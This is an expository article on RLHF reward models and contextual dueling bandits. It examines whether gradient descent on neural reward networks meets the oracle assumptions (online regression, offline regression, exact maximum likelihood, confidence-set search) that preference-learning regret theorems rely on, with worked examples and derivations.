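# Can reward networks trained by gradient descent serve as the oracles that preference-learning theorems assume?

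## Reward models, comparisons and the idea of an assumed solver

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adapts language models to human judgement. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, called a reward model or reward network, learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

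Many theorems about how well an algorithm can learn from such comparisons assume an oracle, a subroutine that fits a reward function to data as well as the proof requires. The proof does not specify how the oracle does this. The solver, the program that developers run in place of the oracle, is usually gradient descent on a neural network, which has no general guarantee of fitting the data that well.

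### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison is one data point consisting of a context, two candidate responses, and a label showing which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The context is a question about who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The label doesn't record how much better the preferred response was.

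The Bradley–Terry model supplies the missing link between labels and scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the first response wins with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If two responses have rewards 1.0 and 0.6, the better one wins a comparison with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 0.60. It therefore loses about four comparisons in ten, and even a learner given the exact rewards would mispredict the label about that often.

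The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level. Large differences are also hard to measure. A gap of 4 gives a win probability of 98.2% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so a reward network that mistakes one for the other will predict labels almost as well as the true rewards would. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this effect saturation.

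### Training a reward network

To build a reward network, developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ in context $x$. If the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss on that comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

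The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the observed label. If the network scores two responses 1.0 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.51 when the first is preferred and 0.91 when the second is. Minimising the average loss over the dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

Stochastic gradient descent starts from some initial weights and draws a comparison at random (in practice, a small batch). It computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another comparison. For the logistic loss, each step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the outcome that didn't occur. In the example, this strength is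 0.40 when the favourite wins and 0.60 when it loses.

Whether these steps lead to the lowest possible loss depends on the shape of the loss function. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), prove that for convex losses, after $T$ steps of a well-chosen size, the average of the weights visited has an expected loss within $B\rho/\sqrt{T}$ of the minimum, where $B$ bounds the size of the gradients and $\rho$ is the starting distance from a best solution.

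A linear reward meets the condition. Let $r(x,y) = \eta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\eta$ the weights to learn. The difference between two rewards is then $\eta$ times the difference between their feature lists. Because this is linear in $\eta$, the logistic loss is convex. Liu and colleagues observe that the problem becomes a logistic regression on feature differences, which is a routine computation in statistics.

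A neural network breaks the condition. Its output depends on products of weights from different layers, with nonlinear functions in between, so a loss that is convex in the network's output is usually not convex in its weights, as *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) explains. Consider a network with one input $z$ and two hidden neurons, each of which multiplies $z$ by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network adds the two results. With weights 1 and −1, it computes $|z|$. It also computes $|z|$ with weights −1 and 1, because reordering the neurons of a hidden layer never changes the network's function (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026). Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. If the true reward is $|z|$, the two settings have the same loss,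 but the midpoint has a higher loss because it gives each option in every comparison a probability of 1/2. A convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

On a nonconvex loss, gradient methods are usually guaranteed only to converge to a critical point, where the slope is zero. That point may be the global minimum, another local minimum or a saddle point. Hardt and Recht consider it a worthy goal to prove that stochastic gradient methods minimise the training loss of large networks, and they say theorists have made some progress towards it. Lambert reports that developers most often train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, so they deliberately stop before minimising the training loss exactly.

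### The contextual dueling bandit

So far the comparisons have been a fixed pile. Much of the theory deals with a learner that decides what to compare next, and its standard model is the contextual dueling bandit. In each round:

1. the learner sees a context;
2. it chooses two actions;
3. it finds out which of them won.

In RLHF, the context is a prompt and the actions are two responses. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, also have search engines in mind, where a site can interleave results from two ranking methods and count clicks as votes. The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, because the learner gets information only about what it plays.

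Theorists judge the learner by its decision regret, the cumulative shortfall of its chosen actions against the best ones. Zhang and colleagues define the regret of a round as twice the reward of the best action minus the rewards of the two chosen. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. Comparing the best with the middle one gives a regret of 0.4, and comparing the middle one with the worst gives 1.2. Comparing the best response with itself gives zero regret, but the outcome is a coin toss and provides no information, so a learner that does not yet know the best response has to incur some regret to find it. Saha and Krishnamurthy measure decision regret in preferences instead of rewards, by how far a rival who knew the true preferences could expect to beat the learner's choices.

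Prediction regret is the cumulative loss of a learner's forecasts minus the loss of the best function in some class, chosen in hindsight. Random labels also add to the best function's loss, so subtracting it removes most of the penalty for bad luck. Low prediction regret does not by itself guarantee low decision regret. A learner that always duels the 0.6 response against the 0.2 response will soon predict, correctly, that the first wins 60% of the time. Its forecasts will then be close to perfect, but its decision regret will still grow by 1.2 every round.

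Most of these theorems also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward or preference function belongs to the class being fitted. Under this assumption, low prediction regret implies that the forecasts approach the true win probabilities. Otherwise, a learner could match the best function in the class and still predict poorly. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realizability, no learner can make their version of decision regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. For a reward network, realizability means that some setting of the weights computes the true rewards, but it does not guarantee that training will find that setting.

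### Reductions, oracles and running time

A reduction solves a hard problem by breaking it into simpler ones that existing methods can solve. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of sorting items into $k$ classes by training $k$ yes-or-no predictors, one per class. In the dueling bandit, the hard problem is to make decisions and the simpler one is to predict outcomes.

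In Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, all the learning happens in the oracle. In each round, the oracle predicts the outcome of every possible duel among the $K$ actions. The algorithm uses these predictions to compute a probability for each action, by solving a small convex problem that balances favouring likely winners against exploring. It then draws two actions with those probabilities, runs the duel, and passes the label to the oracle. Their theorem bounds decision regret after $T$ rounds by a constant times $\sqrt{K \cdot T \cdot \text{prediction regret}}$.

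Theorists assume an oracle because the obvious alternative, scoring every network in the class, takes too much computation. A class of reward networks with 1,000 weights, each of which can take two values, has $2^{1000}$ members, or about $10^{301}$. Exponential weights, a classical forecasting method, would need only modest data for this class, because its prediction regret is proportional to the natural logarithm of the class size, here about 693. But the method keeps a running score for every member, which no computer could do for a class this large. In *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022), Zhu and Mineiro give the inefficiency of enumerating an exponentially large class as the reason for assuming an oracle.

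An algorithm is "oracle-efficient" if it runs fast and provably works, given access to the oracle. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, require few calls and a small total running time. Their algorithm needs on the order of $\log T$ calls over $T$ rounds, so doubling the length of a run adds only a constant number of calls. They say that standard machine-learning libraries can implement the oracle in practice, but the formal definition does not require this. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, count each call as taking time proportional to the length of the query, however long the answer takes to compute. An algorithm can therefore be oracle-efficient even if answering a single query would take too long to be feasible.

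A reduction can even make the inner problem harder than necessary. In a small example from Beygelzimer and colleagues, three classes lie in order along a line, and the predictor may cut the line only once. If the reduction creates one yes-or-no problem per class, the predictor will do badly on the problem for the middle class, because no single cut separates that class from the other two. A reduction that compares the classes in pairs avoids this, because one cut can separate any two of them.

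The solver that a regret bound assumes can be very different from the one that people could run, as a recent algorithm by Zhang and colleagues shows. In every round, the algorithm needs the exact minimiser of the logistic loss over all past comparisons, followed by a joint search over actions and over every reward function that fits nearly as well. Their regret bound assumes that both steps succeed exactly. For neural reward models, they suggest a fixed number of updates with Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent, starting from the previous round's weights. They acknowledge that the bound does not cover this version.

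### What is in dispute

The theorems apply to real reward networks only if gradient descent meets the requirements they place on the solver. If it falls slightly short, regret might increase only slightly, or the guarantee might fail altogether. Even where the theorems hold, the reduction may have only moved the computational hardness into the solver without removing any of it.

Many practitioners and theorists treat gradient descent as a good enough oracle, relying on what Rohatgi and Foster call the "basic ansatz" of supervised learning, that it finds good minimisers. Some want a proof of this, and have one for special cases such as extremely wide networks. Others argue from results in complexity theory that no efficient training method can guarantee good minimisers for neural networks in general. Defenders of oracles reply that the assumption is still useful because it isolates the hard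 part of the problem in a subroutine that others can study and improve.

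## What the theorems ask of the solver

A proof that relies on an oracle assumes only that the oracle's output satisfies a certain inequality. This inequality is much more demanding in some theorems than in others. Some theorems require good forecasts on any sequence of comparisons, even one chosen by an adversary. Others require a good fit to randomly drawn comparisons, the exact best fit, or the answer to a search problem that goes beyond fitting.

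### Online regression

Saha and Krishnamurthy call their algorithm for the contextual dueling bandit MinMaxDB. It needs an online regression oracle, which forecasts each outcome before seeing it. The outcome $y_t$ is +1 if the first action wins and −1 if it loses, so a forecast of 0.2 corresponds to a win probability of 0.6. Write $z_t$ for the context and pair of actions in round $t$, and $\mathcal{F}$ for the class of candidate functions. The forecasts $\hat y_t$ must satisfy

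$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(y_t - \hat y_t\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) \;+\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(y_t - f(z_t)\big)^2$$

for every sequence of inputs and outcomes, where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$ is a known bound that grows more slowly than $T$. In other words, the prediction regret, measured in squared error, is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. "Every sequence" includes those that an adversary devises after studying the earlier forecasts.

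The inequality restricts only the forecasts, so the oracle may be improper, meaning that its predictor can lie outside $\mathcal{F}$. For example, it could forecast with a weighted average of many functions in $\mathcal{F}$, whereas a proper oracle must return a member of $\mathcal{F}$.

As the previous section described, the algorithm turns the oracle's forecasts $\hat y(a,b)$ for all pairs among the $K$ actions into probabilities $p(1), \dots, p(K)$, and draws a duel from them. It draws the two actions independently, and it chooses the probabilities so that every action $i$ satisfies

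$$\sum_{b} \hat y(i,b)\,p(b) + \frac{2}{\gamma\, p(i)} \le \frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

The sum is the predicted advantage of action $i$ over a random draw from $p$. The other term on the left grows as action $i$ becomes rarer, so an action can have a low probability only if the oracle predicts that it usually loses. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how heavily the algorithm relies on the forecasts. With three responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, forecasts that match the true preferences, and $\gamma = 100$, the right-hand side is 0.15. Equal probabilities violate the condition for the best response, where the left-hand side is about 0.25. Probabilities of 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05 satisfy all three conditions.

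These conditions turn accurate forecasts into good decisions. Let $f^\star(i,b)$ be the true preference and $e(i,b) = f^\star(i,b) - \hat y(i,b)$ the forecast's error. Since both actions come from $p$, the decision regret of a round is the largest value, over rivals $i$, of $\sum_b f^\star(i,b)\,p(b)$. This sum splits into the predicted advantage and the average error. For any error $e$,

$$e \le \frac{1}{\gamma\, p(i)} + \frac{\gamma\, p(i)}{4}\, e^2,$$

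because the right-hand side minus the left is a perfect square. Averaging over $b$ and applying the condition on the probabilities gives

$$\text{decision regret of the round} \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e(a,b)^2\big],$$

where the expectation is over the duel that the algorithm actually draws. A rare action contributes little to this expectation, and the term $2/(\gamma\,p(i))$ compensates for that.

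If the true preference function belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, the oracle's guarantee keeps the total squared error over all rounds below $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$. The decision regret is then at most $5KT/\gamma + \gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)/4$, and choosing $\gamma = \sqrt{20KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$ makes the two terms equal:

$$\text{decision regret} \;\le\; \sqrt{5\,K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} \qquad \text{for } T \ge 4K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

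For smaller $T$ the formula exceeds $T$, which is the most regret a learner can incur. With 10 actions and a prediction regret of 1,000, the theorem starts to apply at 40,000 rounds. It limits average decision regret per round to 0.22 after a million rounds and 0.022 after 100 million.

The value of $\gamma$ depends on $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)$, so someone who runs MinMaxDB with a neural network must fix in advance an upper bound on the network's prediction regret, even if the network predicts well. By contrast, Saha and Krishnamurthy show that the action probabilities need only be approximately right, since a small slack changes only the constant in MinMaxDB's regret bound.

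Such a number exists for some classes, as the previous section noted for exponential weights on a finite class. For linear functions of $d$ features, the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster achieves order $d \log(T/d)$. Online gradient descent on the same functions has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{T}$, which raises the bound on decision regret from roughly $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds, that is an increase from 1,000 to about 32,000, ignoring constants. The same reduction can therefore give a strong or a weak result for a single class, depending on what has been proved about the solver.

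### Regret against the best function, or closeness to the true one

MinMaxDB adapts SquareCB, an algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits, in which the learner picks one action and observes a numerical loss. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) introduced SquareCB in *Beyond UCB* to avoid the oracle that many earlier algorithms relied on, a subroutine that finds the best decision rule for a dataset. That problem, called cost-sensitive classification, is intractable even for simple classes, so implementations used heuristics. SquareCB relies instead on regression, which is easier because it has a closed-form solution for simple classes and suits gradient-based methods.

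SquareCB uses an explicit formula where MinMaxDB has to solve a small convex problem. It finds the action with the lowest predicted loss, gives every other action the probability $1/(K + \gamma \cdot \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference in predicted loss, and leaves the rest for the favourite. With three actions, predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\gamma = 100$, the probabilities are about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the decision regret is at most

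$$4\sqrt{K T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + 8\sqrt{K T \log(2/\delta)}.$$

They give two versions of what the oracle must do. Assumption 2a is the requirement that Saha and Krishnamurthy adopted, low prediction regret against the best function in hindsight on every sequence. Assumption 2b asks only that the forecasts stay close to the true function $f^\star$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat y_t - f^\star(z_t)\big)^2 \le \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

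This must still hold for every sequence of contexts and actions, including ones that depend on the oracle's earlier forecasts. But the labels must now come from the true function plus noise.

Under realizability, 2a implies 2b with high probability. To see why, suppose that the true value is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.5. The truth has an expected squared loss of 0.96, because the label is random, and the forecast has an expected squared loss of 1.05. The difference, 0.09, is $(0.5-0.2)^2$. In general, the expected excess loss of a forecast over the truth equals its squared distance from the truth, as long as the oracle makes the forecast before the label appears. Summed over rounds, this excess is the regret against $f^\star$. It can't exceed the regret against the best function in hindsight, because $f^\star$ is one of the candidates.

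The converse is false, because an algorithm can satisfy 2b and still do badly when an adversary picks the labels. Foster and Rakhlin introduced 2b because requiring good performance on arbitrary labels may rule out efficient algorithms for some classes. 2b is also the more natural target for reward networks, since the best function in hindsight is an odd benchmark when the network is large enough to fit any labels.

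The derivation of MinMaxDB's bound used only closeness to the truth, so 2b is enough there too. Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that this widens the theorem's scope. If annotators' preferences drift slowly, no single function in the class is correct throughout, but some forecasting methods can still track the changing truth closely enough.

Nor does the choice of squared loss matter much. Foster and Rakhlin observe that any strongly convex loss, a category that includes the logarithmic loss, leads to a guarantee of the 2b type. The logistic loss used to train reward networks is the logarithmic loss applied to win probabilities, so nothing in the theorems conflicts with the usual training objective. (Strong convexity here concerns the loss as a function of the forecast. As a function of a network's weights, the loss remains nonconvex.)

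### Offline regression

An online oracle has to predict well on whatever inputs come next. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, show that a contextual bandit algorithm can use an offline regression oracle instead if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution. In RLHF, this condition would mean that prompts are drawn at random from a fixed pool.

Their oracle receives $n$ examples in which a fixed, possibly randomised rule $p$ chose the actions. It returns a predictor $\hat f$ which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

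$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim p(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(\hat f(x,a) - f^\star(x,a)\big)^2\Big] \le \mathcal{E}(n).$$

The left-hand side is the average squared error on fresh examples from the same source as the training data, and $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is a known bound that shrinks as $n$ grows. Again, $\hat f$ need not belong to the class.

A bandit learner doesn't naturally produce such data, because its choices depend on everything it has seen. Simchi-Levi and Xu's algorithm, FALCON+, avoids this problem by working in epochs. At the start of each epoch, it calls the oracle once, on data from the previous epoch only. It then uses the resulting predictor, with SquareCB's formula for choosing actions, until the epoch ends. Because the rule for choosing actions doesn't change within an epoch, the examples from that epoch are independent draws, as the oracle requires. In each new epoch, $\gamma$ grows in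 proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so the algorithm explores less as its predictor improves.

If each epoch is twice as long as the last, a million rounds take about 20 epochs. A learner that knows the number of rounds in advance can use fewer epochs. For a million rounds, Simchi-Levi and Xu's alternative schedule ends its epochs after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds, so the oracle fits a function only four times. Fitting this infrequently suits human annotation, which tends to arrive in batches, whereas an online oracle needs each label before it makes the next forecast.

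The decision regret is typically of order $T\sqrt{K\,\mathcal{E}(T)}$. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$, the best possible $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$. When contexts are independent, regret with the weaker oracle therefore grows at the same rate as with an online oracle.

Simchi-Levi and Xu call access to an online oracle "a much stronger (and relatively restrictive) assumption", mainly for computational reasons. Statisticians have efficient offline methods for many classes, but efficient and optimal online methods only for particular ones. For a general finite class, the known online algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the class in every round. They add that an online oracle can easily be turned into an offline one, but that no general conversion in the other direction exists for fully adversarial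 problems. Qin and Zhang also consider the offline assumption milder, but they stress that the guarantees with offline oracles applied to independent contexts, whereas SquareCB's bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts.

For neural networks, the most attractive feature of this requirement is that it leaves open how the oracle finds $\hat f$. Simchi-Levi and Xu explicitly allow stochastic gradient descent and don't ask it to minimise the training loss exactly. Instead, $\mathcal{E}(n)$ has to cover the error from every source:

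- approximation error, if no function in the class equals the true one;
- estimation error, because the sample is finite and noisy;
- optimisation error, because training stops short of the best fit.

Including optimisation error in $\mathcal{E}(n)$ doesn't make that error small. FALCON+ uses $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to set $\gamma$, so a developer must know a valid bound on the total error. For a network trained by gradient descent, the optimisation error is the hard part to bound.

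Even with perfect optimisation, the rates for networks can be very slow. As an example, Simchi-Levi and Xu plug in an error bound for deep networks that Farrell and colleagues published in 2021. If the true reward function has smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives that stay bounded) and the context has $d$ dimensions, the decision regret grows as

$$T^{\frac{\beta + 2d}{2\beta + 2d}},$$

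up to logarithmic factors. For $\beta = 2$ and $d = 100$ the exponent is 202/204, or about 0.99. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per round falls by only 13% over the first million rounds. Halving it would take $2^{102}$ rounds, about $5 \times 10^{30}$. Real reward functions may have much more structure than smoothness, and a network might exploit that structure. But a guarantee based on smoothness alone says almost nothing at this dimension, and it concerns a statistical estimator. A developer would still have to show that a training run reaches an equally good network.

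These results concern numerical rewards, and extending them to comparisons took another five years. In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Saha and Schapire (2025) replace the dueling bandit's online oracle with an offline one. They describe online oracles as "computationally infeasible for complex function classes". Their algorithm chooses actions by solving a regularised min-max problem, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for continuous action spaces of dimension $d$. In an alternative version of the same work, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits*, they state a bound of order $K\sqrt{T}$, also up to logarithmic factors, for $K$ actions and general preferences, which need not come from underlying rewards. They use the same measure of decision regret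 as MinMaxDB and present the result as the first efficient, near-optimal algorithm for general preferences with an offline oracle.

### Exact maximum likelihood

Much of the theory written specifically for RLHF takes a more direct route. It assumes that the learner can find the exact maximum-likelihood function in the class. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, build on a lemma about this function. Suppose that the class contains $N$ preference functions, each giving a win probability $P(z)$ for every comparison $z$, and that the true function $P^\star$ is one of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood function $\hat P$ satisfies

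$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\hat P(z_i) - P^\star(z_i)\big)^2 \le 2\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

Wu and colleagues print the bound without the factor of 2, but the standard argument, given below, needs it.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the average error per comparison shrinks as data accumulate. For the class of $2^{1000}$ networks from the previous section and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 1,400. With a million comparisons, the mean squared error is therefore at most 0.0014, or a typical error of under 4 percentage points in the win probability. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound on the typical error rises to 37 points, which makes it nearly useless.

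The proof compares each candidate $P$ with the truth. For a single comparison, consider the ratio of the probability that $P$ gives the observed label to the probability that $P^\star$ gives it. The expected square root of this ratio is at most $1 - \Delta^2/2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two win probabilities. Over $n$ comparisons, these factors multiply to at most $\exp(-\tfrac12 \sum_i \Delta_i^2)$. A nonnegative quantity rarely exceeds its expected value by a large factor, and the chance that this one does so by a factor of $N/\delta$ is at most $\delta/N$. Adding up these chances over all $N$ candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

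$$\tfrac12\big(\log\text{-likelihood of } P - \log\text{-likelihood of } P^\star\big) \;\le\; \log\frac{N}{\delta} - \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i^2.$$

This is the first step that uses the solver. Because $\hat P$ has the highest likelihood in the class and $P^\star$ belongs to the class, the left-hand side is at least zero for $\hat P$. Rearranging gives the lemma.

This argument requires a proper oracle, one that returns a member of the class, because the sum over $N$ candidates covers only those members. The oracle must also find the global maximum, or at least a function that fits the data as well as the true reward function does. A developer can measure a network's training loss but cannot directly tell how far it is above the true reward function's loss.

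Under the Bradley–Terry model, accurate probabilities also imply accurate reward differences, as long as the probabilities aren't too close to 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which keeps win probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. The error in a reward difference is then at most about five times the error in the corresponding probability.

To turn accurate estimates into good policies, Wu and colleagues rely on a feature of RLHF that ordinary bandits lack. Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model they had before this stage of training. The objective is the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For a reward function $R$, the best policy is

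$$\pi(a|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a|x)\, e^{\eta R(x,a)}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, each response remains between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy $\pi_0$. Even the best policy can produce every response that $\pi_0$ can, so the learner needs no separate exploration mechanism.

The resulting algorithm is very simple. In each round, it takes one response from the current policy and one from $\pi_0$, obtains a label, finds the exact maximum-likelihood function for all comparisons so far, and adopts the best policy for that function. Wu and colleagues call this greedy sampling, because the algorithm treats its estimate as if it were the truth. Its regret under the Bradley–Terry model is of order

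$$e^{\eta} \cdot d \cdot \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the class. The eluder dimension measures how often functions that agree on the past comparisons can still disagree on the next one.

This regret grows with the logarithm of $T$ (as long as the eluder dimension grows no faster), while MinMaxDB's grows with $\sqrt{T}$. The improvement comes from the penalty, which makes the objective smoothly curved around the best policy. A small error in the estimated reward therefore lowers the objective only in proportion to the square of the error, and the lemma bounds squared errors. However, the two regrets measure different things, since the logarithmic one counts only the shortfall against the best penalised policy. The constant can also be large, because it includes the factor $e^{\eta}$, which is 2.7 when $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\eta = 10$.

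Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed dataset. One exact fit gives a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best if the number of comparisons is of order $1/\epsilon$ times a coefficient for how well the data cover $\pi_0$'s responses.

The paper also reports simulations with six actions, linear preference models and $\eta = 1$. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher cumulative regret than algorithms that explore deliberately. The simulations support the statistical part of the theory, but because fitting linear Bradley–Terry rewards is a convex problem, they don't test whether gradient descent on a deep network could serve as the oracle.

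In the online version, the learner also needs an exact fit after every round, whereas FALCON+ needs only about $\log T$ fits and tolerates a bounded error in each.

### Searching a confidence set

Some algorithms need to know which other reward functions are still consistent with the data. They can use a confidence set, which contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within $\log(N/\delta)$ of the maximum. The proof of the maximum-likelihood lemma shows that, with high probability, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true function's by more than this amount, so the set very probably contains the true function.

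An optimistic algorithm acts as if the most favourable reward function in the set were correct, which leads it to try responses it has little data on. A pessimistic algorithm looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable function in the set. Pessimism is common when the dataset is fixed, because the learner can't collect new comparisons to correct an overestimate of an unusual response's reward.

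Both require more than fitting a reward function, which takes one minimisation of the training loss. Pessimism requires a search over policies, and judging each policy takes a further search, among all the reward functions that fit nearly as well as the best, for the one that makes the policy look worst. The algorithm by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, has the optimistic version of this difficulty, a joint search over actions and reward functions.

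Other optimistic algorithms add a bonus to the fitted reward wherever the data leave it uncertain. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse one for a general family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. For a reward function $R$, let $R(x,a,b)$ stand for the difference $R(x,a) - R(x,b)$. After $t$ comparisons $(x_i, a_i, b_i)$, the uncertainty about a new comparison $(x,a,b)$ is

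$$U(x,a,b) = \max_{R_1, R_2} \frac{|R_1(x,a,b) - R_2(x,a,b)|}{\sqrt{\xi + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \big(R_1(x_i,a_i,b_i) - R_2(x_i,a_i,b_i)\big)^2}},$$

where $\xi$ is a small positive constant. A large value means that two reward functions in the class nearly agree on all past comparisons and still disagree on the new one. The bonus is $U$ times a constant of order $\sqrt{\log(NT/\delta)}$, capped at 1. With it, the algorithm achieves regret of order $\log T$ when the eluder dimension is small.

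For linear rewards, a short matrix formula gives an upper bound on $U$. For neural networks, the learner would have to find two networks that maximise the ratio, and repeat this for each new context and pair of responses. This is a nonconvex problem with no labels to fit. A search that stops at a local maximum underestimates $U$, so the bonus may be too low where the learner should explore. Wu, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the step "generally entails nontrivial optimization", and propose a second algorithm that avoids computing $U$.

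Avoiding such searches was also a main motive for greedy sampling. Wu and colleagues consider optimisation within a confidence set computationally infeasible outside simple settings such as linear models and small tables. They wanted to compare greedy sampling with an earlier optimistic method for general preferences but found that method too hard to implement even with six actions, so they used a substitute that draws several candidate responses and keeps the best.

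Optimistic algorithms also face a statistical obstacle. Simchi-Levi and Xu explain that these algorithms need confidence bounds that narrow at each individual context, while regression guarantees for a general class hold only on average over contexts. An optimistic algorithm can therefore fail even if its oracle works perfectly. Foster and Rakhlin cite a case in which one such algorithm incurs regret proportional to $T$, which means it never learns to choose well.

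### The requirements side by side

The table lists the requirements with the guarantees they support, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| What the oracle must do | Data it must handle | Proper or improper | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online regression, Assumption 2a: predict nearly as well as the best function in hindsight | Any sequence of inputs and labels, even adversarial | Improper allowed | Decision regret $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}$, under realizability |
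| Online regression, Assumption 2b: stay close to the true function | Any sequence of inputs, with labels from the true function plus noise | Improper allowed | The same |
| Offline regression: predict well on fresh examples | Independent examples from one distribution, for any fixed rule for choosing actions | Improper allowed | Decision regret $T\sqrt{K\,\mathcal{E}(T)}$ with numerical rewards; $K\sqrt{T}$ with comparisons (Saha and Schapire) |
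| Exact maximum likelihood: return the best fit in the class | All comparisons so far, with labels from a true function in the class | Proper | Total squared error $\log(N/\delta)$ on those comparisons; with a KL penalty, regret $e^{\eta}\, d \log(NT/\delta)$ |
| Confidence-set search: find the extreme reward functions that still fit | All comparisons so far, plus each new context and pair of actions | Proper | Regret of order $\log T$ for penalised objectives, if the eluder dimension is small |

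## The view that gradient descent is a good enough solver

People who assume a regression oracle is available usually compare it with the classification oracle it replaced in many bandit algorithms. Foster, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles*, called a regression oracle "a rather mild assumption" because regression is common and can often be done efficiently. They added that practitioners usually approximate the classification oracle by regression anyway.

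Their formal oracle is more demanding than this argument suggests, because it must take any set of weighted examples and return the function in the class with exactly the smallest weighted squared error. A formula gives the answer for linear functions but not for neural networks, so the argument has to rest on what Rohatgi and Foster call the basic ansatz (a working assumption justified by its results) that gradient descent finds good minimisers. They think this ansatz underlies much of the empirical progress in reinforcement learning and game playing, and they grant that the best methods may have no provable guarantees. Apart from proofs for special cases, this progress is the only support for the ansatz.

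### Why a working assumption might be enough

When a theorem assumes an oracle, its proof does not depend on how the solver works, so a better solver gives a better guarantee without a new proof. For example, the bound on MinMaxDB's decision regret is proportional to the square root of the prediction regret, so cutting a network's prediction regret to a quarter of its previous value halves the bound. But MinMaxDB takes a bound on prediction regret as an input. If a developer doesn't know that the network has improved and leaves the input unchanged, the bound on decision regret falls by only three-eighths.

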